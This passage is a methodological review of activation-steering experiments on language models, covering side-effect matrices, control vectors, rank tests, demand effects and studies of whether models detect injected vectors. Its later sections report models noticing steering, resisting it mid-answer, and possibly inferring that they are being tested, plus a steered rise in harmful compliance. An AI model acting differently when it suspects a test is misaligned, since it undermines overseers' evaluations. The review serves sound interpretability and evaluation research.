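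In each Gemma model, 15 of the 67 vectors did not reliably move their target behaviour in the intended direction, and in Qwen 20 did not. The rest averaged 22 to 33 significant side effects, depending on the model, but individual vectors varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards the detection of harmful intent affected 9. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest that the study could detect. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in the initiative score when the model was steered towards explaining policies clearly.

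These side effects were correlated. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix, ranging from terse answers to ones that show initiative, explain in depth and guide the reader step by step. In the same models' unsteered answers, the largest pattern accounted for only 9–10%. So vectors with very different names often have much the same effect of making answers more or less elaborate.

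This complicates experiments on honesty or sycophancy. If a judge gives elaborate answers more credit, many vectors will raise the score, whatever trait they are named after. Correcting for answer length wouldn't solve the problem, because length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. A better comparison is a vector built for elaboration. But elaboration doesn't explain all the side effects, since about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the dominant pattern.

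The study also shows that some behaviours move more easily than others, which is why comparing down the column matters. The choice of behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in effect size, whereas the choice of vector alone explained 5–15%.

The matrix falls short of Campbell and Fiske's standard because it measures many traits with only one method, a judge model working from a common template. The judge's habits could therefore make behaviours that are separate in the text appear related. A judge from another model family agreed closely on the answers it rescored (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the two models may share habits. When one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the study's own standard for only four. The broad finding that side effects are common probably still holds, but any single entry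 in the matrix is much less certain.

### Forecasting the side effects

Measuring 67 behaviours for every new vector takes a lot of compute, so a quick way to predict side effects would help researchers decide what to test. Even if similar vectors tend to have similar effects, the cosine similarity between two vectors is a limited predictor because it is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

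The study's own method takes two things from unsteered text. One is a probe for each behaviour, r, trained at a later layer. The other is a matrix W, fitted to predict the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. The predicted effect of a vector v on a behaviour is

r·(Wv)

W maps the vector to the later layer, and the probe predicts the behaviour from the result. The researchers compared this prediction with judged answers from models they actually steered, so the test isn't circular, even though it resembles the circular check in which a probe reads the vector that the researcher has just added.

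The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for held-out vectors. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that a probe could reliably detect.

| Basis for the prediction | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe readings during actual steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
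| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but falls far short of the ceiling. It is more useful for the direction of a side effect than for its size. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ranking behaviours by how easily other vectors had moved them worked better than the forecast for predicting size.

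In the third row, the researchers did run the intervention and applied the probes to the real change in later activations, yet the readings still matched the judged behaviour only moderately. This matters for internal checks in general, because a probe can recognise a behaviour in ordinary text and still measure poorly how steering changes it. Researchers can therefore use the forecast to choose which columns to include in the matrix, but not to fill them in.

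### Side effects on safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects with established benchmarks instead of one judge. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five steering methods. Then they tested each steered model on 17 datasets, grouped into seven areas. Their summary of the side effects, which they call entanglement, is

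entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over all datasets outside the steered area)

If four such datasets change by +3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(25/4) = 2.5. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling. But the formula treats predicted and unexplained side effects alike, and it can't distinguish one large drop from many small changes. With sixteen datasets, a 20-point drop on one gives an entanglement of 5, and so does a 5-point change on every one. A researcher defending a particular conclusion still needs the change on each dataset.

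Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever area the researchers steered. The highest average change for an area exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. The largest single loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case, so a team that checked its honesty vector only on reasoning benchmarks could miss a large change in sycophancy.

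Some side effects had no consistent direction. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. It also produced the least improvement relative to entanglement. Siu and colleagues divided the intended improvement by the entanglement for each combination of method and model, and for hallucination the ratio was below 1 in 13 of 15 combinations. For harmful requests, two of the five methods achieved ratios between 4 and 10 in the models for which they had results. Entanglement therefore depends on the combination of vector, method and model, so a clean result for one combination is weak evidence that another will be clean.

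Fine-tuning a model can change what steering does to it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps with others. Whether or not this explanation is right, a matrix measured on a base model needs to be measured again after fine-tuning.

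### Anger, disgust and the choice of scale

Emotions are a good test of discriminant evidence because the neighbouring concepts are obvious. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at increasing strengths. They then asked 190 people to rate every text on all six emotions, from 0 to 7, and on comprehensibility.

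Five of the six vectors raised the emotion they targeted. Between no steering and the highest strength, ratings of disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86, fear from 0.85 to 4.80, and anger from 0.91 to 3.10. The surprise vector did not work, and ratings of surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18.

The readers also found texts steered towards anger more disgusted and sadder, texts steered towards disgust angrier, and texts steered towards fear sadder. An automatic emotion classifier did not detect most of this overlap. Its scores for the other emotions mostly stayed flat or fell as the steering got stronger. It also misclassified the texts steered towards anger, with its disgust score rising from 0.2 to above 0.5 and its anger score rising only from about 0.05 to 0.2.

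The classifier and the readers disagreed partly because they used different scales. The classifier's probabilities for the emotions must sum to 1, so when one goes up, the others together must go down, but readers could rate a text as both very angry and very disgusted. A researcher who relied on the classifier would have reported that the vectors were more specific to their target emotions than the readers' ratings indicated.

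Whether the overlap is a fault depends on the theory being tested. Angry people are often disgusted too, so a perfect anger vector might well raise both ratings. But a study that claims anger in particular makes a model refuse requests would need to separate the two. For example, it could show that the disgust vector causes fewer refusals than the anger vector when both raise disgust ratings by the same amount.

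Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested the same six emotions in models that read images. They built vectors from photographs of faces and added them to the activations of new photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the log probability of the injected emotion rose by 4.96 on average, roughly a 140-fold increase in probability, while the log probability of the five competing emotions fell by 1.43. Subtracting the vectors reversed the pattern.

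The fall in the competing emotions is weaker evidence than it seems, again because the probabilities must sum to 100%. A vector that acted only on "angry", raising its probability from 10% to 69%, would still cut each competing emotion to about a third of its former probability.

Other results in the study are better discriminant evidence because they come from questions about something other than the emotion. Steering changed the model's answer about the emotion on 47% of images but its answer about the person's gender on only 2%. The anger and fear vectors also shifted its judgement from "safe" towards "dangerous", and the happiness vector shifted it the other way. Theory predicts these off-diagonal effects, and a vector that merely favoured the word "angry" would not be expected to produce them.

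Xing and colleagues also obtained convergent evidence by building a second set of vectors from written stories. These had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31 with the vectors from photographs, yet they had similar effects on how the models read faces. An accidental feature of the photographs, such as lighting, is unlikely to explain effects that the stories also produced.

### When any push would do

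All of these effects might come from the size of the change to the activations rather than its direction. A large enough change in almost any direction may alter behaviour, just as any loud noise would change how people perform in a laboratory. To test this explanation, the researcher applies control vectors, which match the original in size but point in other directions, and checks whether they have the same effect.

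Steering with random directions sometimes does very little. It had almost no effect on the emotions that Qwen3-VL reported. In the study of 67 behaviours, it moved the judge's scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this test covered only six entries and one random seed.

In other settings, a random direction has a substantial effect. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had OLMo-3.1-32B write long stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be social (one that changes relationships or social structure) and steered along the probe's direction. A language model then labelled the events in 100 stories per condition. Without steering, about 40% of the events in an average story were social. The table shows how much this share changed, in percentage points, at the two highest steering strengths.

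| Direction | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Social direction, added | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Social direction, subtracted | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction, added | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random direction was at right angles to the social one and had the same length. Subtracting the social direction seems to work better than adding it when the baseline is no steering, but the order reverses at both strengths when the baseline is the random direction (at the lower strength, +23.7 points for adding and −17.8 for subtracting). The steering effect is real in either comparison, but its size depends on whether the random direction's effect is taken into account.

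The random direction changed what the stories were about but left them readable. None of the 200 stories generated with it at these strengths degenerated, and only one had disruptive repetition, so broken text doesn't explain the direction's effect.

A random vector can even improve performance. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B on a block-stacking puzzle that replaces the names of actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". They collected the model's activations for these words late in successful solutions and injected them early in new attempts. This raised accuracy, but in the first ten layers random vectors of the same size raised it too, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meaning of the words. The real vectors had no clear advantage that depended on their content until about layer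 20. Without the random control, the gains in early layers would have looked like evidence that the model had refined its understanding of the words.

### Choosing a control vector

Control vectors differ in which rival explanations they can exclude.

| Control | How to build it | What it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, matched length | Draw random numbers and rescale | Any push of this size would do | Often too weak |
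| Covariance-matched | Draw at random, but favour directions along which activations naturally vary | Any push along commonly used directions would do | May contain some of the target concept |
| Label-shuffled | Use the same recipe and examples, with labels assigned at random | The recipe or the choice of examples produces the effect | A leftover trace of a dominant property |
| Sign-reversed | Subtract the steering vector | General damage to the model | Misses any rival that reverses too |
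| Neighbouring concept | Use the same recipe for a rival concept | That particular rival | The researcher has to think of the rival |

Random vectors are often too weak a baseline because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, but 90% of the variance lies along just 40 directions. A random vector has only about 40/4,096, or 1%, of its squared length in those directions. The rest lies in directions where activations hardly vary, and later layers may respond little to it. A steering vector built from real activations usually lies much more in the high-variance directions, so it could outperform a random vector merely by disturbing something that the model uses.

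A covariance-matched control removes this advantage. The control is Σ^(1/2)z, rescaled to the length of the steering vector, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and z is a vector of independent random numbers. In the example, about 90% of the control's squared length would lie in the 40 busy directions.

Label-shuffled vectors are already nearly covariance-matched after rescaling, because the difference between the averages of two random halves of n examples has covariance 4Σ/n, where Σ is now the covariance of those examples. A shuffled vector can therefore pick up whatever property dominates the activations, as it probably did in the logic experiment with Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many shuffles and by putting equal numbers of real positive and negative examples in each shuffled group, so that the target difference cancels.

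Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to lower accuracy by subtracting the refined activations. Random vectors did too little damage to be a fair comparison, so the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which action, subtracting, for example, the vector for "stack" where the model was processing "pick up". With the best choice of layers, the correct assignment lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than the shuffled one. This effect is modest, but it is more convincing than a large difference from random noise because the controls were real concept vectors in the wrong places. Similar shuffled controls produced unexplained gains around layer 30, so even this baseline isn't perfectly neutral.

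Reversing the sign takes almost no extra work and catches general damage, which tends to move the outcome the same way whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector. Jung and colleagues saw this in a pilot with Gemma-4-31B. At a moderate strength, adding the social direction lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9. Most of the stories had degenerated, and stories without any recognisable event counted as zero. A team that wanted fewer social events and tried only subtraction would have found a statistically significant drop and counted it as a success.

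Reversing the vector's sign can't rule out an alternative explanation whose effect also reverses. If adding a vector makes the model favour the letter A, subtracting it will make the model disfavour A. When A always marks the honest answer, the result looks exactly like control over honesty.

A neighbouring concept is usually the most informative control, and the hardest to choose. For a vector against sycophancy, good candidates are general disagreement, stubbornness and terseness. If a stubbornness vector makes the model correct its users as often as the anti-sycophancy vector does, the experiment hasn't shown that reduced sycophancy caused the corrections. But some neighbours overlap with the target by nature, since a less sycophantic model does disagree more. If such a neighbour produces part of the effect, that doesn't refute the original claim, but the researcher needs to measure outcomes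 on which the two concepts should have different effects, such as how the model responds when the user is right.

### How many control vectors?

A single control shows what one direction does, not what is typical. Random, covariance-matched and label-shuffled vectors all come from a procedure that a researcher can repeat, which allows a simple rank test. Apply K controls, count those that move the outcome at least as strongly as the steering vector, and compute

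p = (1 + number of controls at least as strong) / (K + 1)

If the steering vector were another draw from the same procedure, it would be equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(K + 1). When the effect could be positive or negative, the researcher ranks the effects by absolute size.

With five controls, the formula can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the steering effect is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls, all weaker than the steering vector, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. A matrix requires more controls, because each added test is another chance of a false alarm. For ten separate tests, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by ten, and reaching the resulting threshold of 0.005 takes 199 controls.

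Testing one random direction on more prompts doesn't show how much other random directions would differ. Jung and colleagues generated 100 stories with their random direction, which gives a fairly precise estimate of that direction's effect, with a confidence interval of −11.2 to −1.9 points at the lower of the two strengths. But they tested only one random direction, so the rank test could not give a p-value below 0.5. They acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

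They also ran into a floor on p-values in another part of the study, where they ran 1,300 tests of their probes with 10,000 random resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but after correction for the number of tests, the strongest result needed a p-value of less than 0.00004. No effect of any size could have been significant, so they rightly did not treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect.

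If running 19 controls would take too much compute, a researcher can assume that control effects follow a bell curve. Suppose five controls change the outcome by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and the steering vector changes it by 17. A t-test for a single new observation then gives a p-value below 0.001, compared with 0.17 from the rank test. The p-value is lower only because of the assumption. Five values are too few to verify it, and a few random directions might have very large effects.

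The test is also fair only if the controls get the same treatment as the steering vector. Researchers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result. If a meaningless vector had a 5% chance of looking impressive at each of 20 layers, and the layers were independent, it would look impressive at one or more of them 64% of the time. Each control therefore needs its own search for the best layer. Sign-reversed and neighbouring vectors don't belong in the ranking because they aren't drawn at random, so researchers should compare them directly with the steering vector.

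### Comparing at equal loss of fluency

Two vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. One may ruin the text at a length where the other has no visible effect. An alternative to matching length is to scale each vector until both damage ordinary language equally, and then compare their effects on the outcome.

A common measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the study of 67 behaviours, the researchers limited each vector to strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20% and screened out repetitive text.

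Suppose neutral text has a perplexity of 10 without steering, and the researcher allows it to rise to 12. The honesty vector might reach this limit at α = 3, and a random vector of the same length only at α = 12. If the random vector at α = 12 moves the honesty score by 2 points and the honesty vector at α = 3 moves it by 20, general damage is a poor explanation for the honesty vector's effect. If both move it by 20, the honesty vector does no better than a random one at the same perplexity, although comparing them both at α = 3 might have made its effect look highly specific. Sadeghi and Becker used this approach to compare directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

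The human ratings of emotion happen to allow the same comparison. Comprehensibility began to fall at moderate steering strengths, so readers may simply have found garbled text disturbing. It fell most steeply with the disgust and surprise vectors. The disgust vector raised disgust ratings more than sixfold, but the surprise vector didn't raise surprise ratings, and at a moderate strength its texts showed no strong emotion of any kind. Poor text alone therefore probably doesn't explain the increase in disgust ratings.

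Fluency is an imperfect measure of damage because it can count part of the intended change as damage. A model steered towards anger should assign calm text a lower probability, so its perplexity on calm text will rise even if its language is flawless. Using dull factual text and reporting the outcome at several levels of damage instead of one both reduce this problem. A model can also remain fluent when an intervention has disturbed it in other ways. The random direction that removed social events from OLMo's stories left nearly all of them readable, so a comparison matched on fluency would still have needed more random directions to show how often they have this effect.

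## Can a model or its judge show demand effects?

Control vectors can rule out many side effects of an intervention, but not distortions caused by the experimental situation. Participants may work out what a researcher expects and act accordingly, and a researcher who expects a result may help to produce it. Psychologists have studied both problems since around 1960. Steering experiments could have similar problems, because their prompts often mention the concept being steered and their judges are often told what to look for.

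### Good subjects and bright rats

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes a search for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Other participants had to tear up each sheet after finishing it, and they also continued for hours. When asked later, they said they had thought the task was an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

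Orne concluded that participants want the study to succeed. They try to work out its purpose, mostly without realizing it, and behave in a way that supports the hypothesis. Orne called all the cues that reveal the hypothesis the experiment's demand characteristics. Very obvious cues may have the opposite effect, because people then overcorrect in trying to be honest.

One experiment imitated research on sensory deprivation but left out the deprivation. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button, while the other was told that they were only controls. The groups differed in the direction that sensory deprivation would predict on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% level. The forms and the button produced effects that researchers usually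 attributed to the deprivation.

A demand effect requires the subject to form a guess about the hypothesis and to change its behaviour because of that guess. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the guess but not of the change in behaviour. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Telling them that the researchers expected generosity raised the share who thought the study predicted large gifts from 14% to 57%, but the average gift rose only from 32 to 35 cents, which was not significant. Across three experiments with 2,252 people, the pooled effect was 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in an earlier meta-analysis, mostly of students tested in person.

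The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied how experimenters' expectations affect results. He gave twelve students five rats each, all of the same strain, to train in a maze. He told six of the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs would probably do badly. The rats that were supposedly good at mazes did better. Rats can't guess a hypothesis, so the two groups of students must have handled their rats or recorded the runs differently.

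A judge model that has been told which answers should sound honest can bias a result, as Rosenthal's students did, regardless of what information the steered model has. Cues in the prompt are harder to classify. A prompt that mentions fear makes fear words more likely in any language model, even one that has no information about what the researcher wants. It produces a demand effect in Orne's sense only if the model infers the researcher's expectation and acts on it. The model might also detect the steering itself, a cue that has no counterpart in human experiments.

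### When the prompt names the concept

Even without an intervention, a prompt can greatly change what a model reports about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whether someone had injected a concept into its activations. With no injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 47% when it first read a poetic text about attention and salience.

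Sample answers in the prompt can also shift a model's self-reports. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad held the intervention fixed in three open models and changed the sample answers before the question. The models' reports about emotion-like states moved towards the samples, but less so when the question explicitly tied the report to the intervention.

Running the same prompt without the vector controls for the prompt's own effect, but a prompt that mentions fear might also amplify a fear vector. The researcher therefore needs a second prompt that doesn't mention the concept, also run with and without the vector. If steering raises refusals by 20 points with the first prompt and by 5 with the second, the first prompt's wording accounts for most of the apparent effect.

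Orne's controls can also be used with language models. In the hypnosis studies, some participants who could not enter hypnosis pretended to be hypnotised, and the experimenter who tested everyone didn't know who was pretending. The pretenders fooled even trained hypnotists. The equivalent is to instruct an unsteered model to answer as a frightened model would. If its answers match the steered model's, the cues in the prompt are enough to produce the result, though they may not be what produced it in the steered model. Orne noted the same limit on what the pretenders could show.

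A researcher can also describe the experiment to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the hypothesis is. Orne recommended doing this with people who had not taken part, because participants might infer the hypothesis from their own behaviour. This takes very little effort with a model, and it directly tests the first step of a demand effect, which is inferring the hypothesis.

### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

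Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected vectors came from 50 random words. Each vector was the activation for the prompt "Tell me about [word]" minus the average activation for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming the concept.

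Claude Opus 4.1, among the best of the models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one odd failure, with the vector for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

A vector might make the model say "yes" more often whatever the question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lindsey also considered whether the model claims a detection to have a reason to talk about the concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

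In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a general lean towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* scored detection by how far the logit for "yes" rose relative to "no", and the strongest injection at the first layer gave an accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection raised "yes" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The accuracy figure was also generous because it counted any rise in "yes" as detection. The model started out favouring "no" by 3.96 logits, and "no" was still the likelier answer on average even after the largest rise.

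*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation in the same model, using "does 1+1=3?" as the control question, but concludes that the model has no bias towards "yes". The result suggests that it does have one, because a correlation that high means that the injections that pushed the model towards reporting a thought also pushed it towards accepting that 1+1=3.

*Detecting the Disturbance* also reports two results that a bias towards answering "yes" can't explain. The model was up to 88% accurate at picking which of ten sentences had received an injection, and up to 83% accurate at picking which of two had received the stronger injection. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers, and most steering is applied in those later layers.

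The blog post *Introspection or Entropy* argues that Lindsey's control could miss a bias towards "yes" because it counts answers instead of measuring logits. Suppose an injection adds 5 to the log odds of "yes". If the log odds start at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model keeps saying "no". If they start at −2, it rises from 12% to 95%. Across 14 open models, the post found that injections shifted the log odds on the detection question and the factual questions by about the same amount on average. But individual models showed large, unexplained differences. The detection question moved up to 4.1 logits further towards "yes" than the factual questions in some models, and up to 2.8 logits less far in others. Injection mostly pulled the log odds towards zero from whichever side they started, which looks more like a loss of confidence than a preference for "yes".

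Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid some of these problems. As a transformer processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers steered the model with a vector while it processed a fixed first exchange, removed the vector, and then asked about an injection. The model therefore could not be reacting to a vector that was still active or to strange words it had written.

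Without an explanation of how such detection could work, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an explanatory document, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Factual questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the objection about logits applies here too. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 80, and the same multiplication would raise a factual question's probability of "yes" from 0.001% to only 0.08%. Questions the model was less certain about, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they shifted more than the detection question.

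Asking the model which concept was injected gives better evidence. Under the most favourable of 24 prompts, a reading near the last layer picked programming, death and truth from a list of nine concepts at least 86% of the time, though it never picked cats or bread. A bias towards answering "yes" can't explain this. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that a trace of the vector in the cache could make the right option more likely without the model recognising that someone had put it there.

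Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, detection reached 54% in Qwen and 32% in Llama at the best layers, with no false alarms in 80 trials without injection. They then used control questions that resembled the detection prompt more closely. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one of the better settings, 29% of Qwen's answers reported feeling as though it had hands, and 16% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection rate was higher than either, so a real effect probably remains at that setting, but it is smaller than the raw rate.

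The models seem to detect that something is unusual much more reliably than they identify what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. When the researchers steered only the prompt and not the answer, Qwen detected injections about as often but named the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. So some of the correct answers came from the vector directly making the concept's name more likely to appear in the text.

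*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a circuit that fits this account. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions, and they suppress other features that produce the default answer "no". Base models, which have had no training as assistants, lack this circuit.

### Does noticing change what the model does?

Training can make detection far more reliable. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43%. None of the models reported an injection on clean inputs.

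In Gemma 2 9B, detection carried over to new kinds of vector only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference-in-means vectors used in training. For vectors built from principal components, detection fell to 1%. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, also trained a small model to detect every injection, but found limited transfer to naming the injected concept.

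Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the detection training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. When steered with a vector for complying with harmful requests, the trained Qwen model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. But it already complied 22 points more often without steering, so much of the gap came from the fine-tuning damaging its safety training. A difference in fluency can also explain the factual result, because under strong steering the original models often produced nonsense, which can't contain the intended wrong answer, while the trained models remained fluent.

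The experiment therefore doesn't show that noticing an intervention makes a model easier to steer. A model fine-tuned for the same time on an unrelated task would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also doesn't test Orne's second step, in which a model would detect the steering, infer what the researcher hopes to find, and change its behaviour to match or defy that hope. This matters most when researchers steer a model to treat a test as real, because a model that notices the vector could infer that it is being tested.

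Some models change course during a steered answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models questions while strengthening a feature unrelated to the questions. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of steered answers, compared with under 1% in four smaller models. In 7,892 unsteered trials, no model restarted.

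Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so a restart doesn't show that the model detected the vector. McKenzie and colleagues copied the beginnings of these off-topic answers into an unsteered run. The unsteered model restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

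The model's behavior after the restart is less clear. With steering still on, its own corrected text scored 54.5 for relevance. When it continued on-topic text of the same length that the researchers supplied, also under steering, the continuation scored 30.4. Some of the difference may come from selection, since the experiment used only episodes in which the correction had worked.

Corrections of this kind can distort an outcome measure. For example, an average score might combine a strong effect in the first paragraph with none in the second. The frequency of corrections also depends on the prompt. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. A researcher who includes such an instruction could conclude that a vector is weak when the prompt is reducing its effect.

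### Is a steered model's report of fear a check on fear?

The easiest manipulation check is to ask the model about its state, such as how it feels after a researcher adds a fear vector. An answer of "afraid" can't confirm that the vector induced fear, because a vector that only makes fear words more likely would produce the same answer.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe the general problem. A report is informative if the intervention changes an internal state and that state causes the report. In causal bypassing, the intervention causes the report by another path. An injected "bread" vector, for example, may make a model say that it is thinking about bread simply by making it talk about bread. Morris and Plunkett consider Lindsey's detection question much safer, because a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with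 the idea of an injection. (They later added that even this might not avoid the problem, and a lean towards "yes" is one way it could fail.)

That defence doesn't help a manipulation check, which has to establish that the disturbance was fear. A correct report of *some* disturbance shows only that the vector affected the model. Bypassing is likely when the model has to name the content of the disturbance.

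Using these reports as a manipulation check would also be circular. Lindsey can mark a report of "bread" as correct only by assuming that the vector represents bread, which is the assumption a manipulation check is supposed to test.

Better questions can rule out the simplest explanations. The researcher can ask for a number on a scale and reverse the scale in half of the runs, so that the model can't give the expected answers just by producing a fear word or favoring one digit. The researcher can also ask about others. If the vector also makes the model describe the user, or a character in a dull story, as afraid, it has probably increased talk about fear in general. Lederman and Mahowald asked about another model for the same reason.

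Even if the model's report passes these tests, it is still disputed whose state it describes. It may describe nobody's, because the vector merely favoured certain words. It may instead describe the state of the assistant, the character that chat models learn to write as. Steering might change which character the model portrays, and a frightened character would report fear. The most demanding possibility is that the model keeps some internal record of its own state and reports from that.

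Lindsey's criteria for introspection are meant to isolate the last of these. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own strange output doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. A model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because that word has become more likely fails this criterion. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

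*Introspection or Entropy* describes a harder case, in which a model detects its own inclination to write about trees and infers that someone has interfered, because assistants don't normally bring up trees for no reason. The report depends on an internal state, but the model reaches it through general knowledge of how the assistant ought to behave. The post doesn't count this as introspection, but others might.

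Training as an assistant clearly affects a model's reports of injections. Lindsey found that base models had no net ability to detect injections, and that some versions trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by 53%. A denial may therefore reflect how the assistant was trained to describe itself rather than a lack of information. An injection can also change whether a model describes a word as intentional. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a bread vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

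Which speaker matters depends on the hypothesis. If the claim is that a frightened assistant refuses more requests, the researcher needs to show a consistent change in the character, and the model's reports are relevant evidence. Those reports are much weaker evidence for a claim about a state that exists apart from the character.

### Blinding the judge

Judge prompts often reveal what the experimenter hopes to find. Lederman and Mahowald gave their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, the name of the injected concept and asked it to be "extremely lenient" about what counted as a correct identification. They found it too permissive at times, and in one experiment they searched the answers for the concept's name instead. A two-stage procedure would avoid this cue. The judge would write down which concept the answer names without being shown the target, and a program or a second judge would then compare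 that concept with the target.

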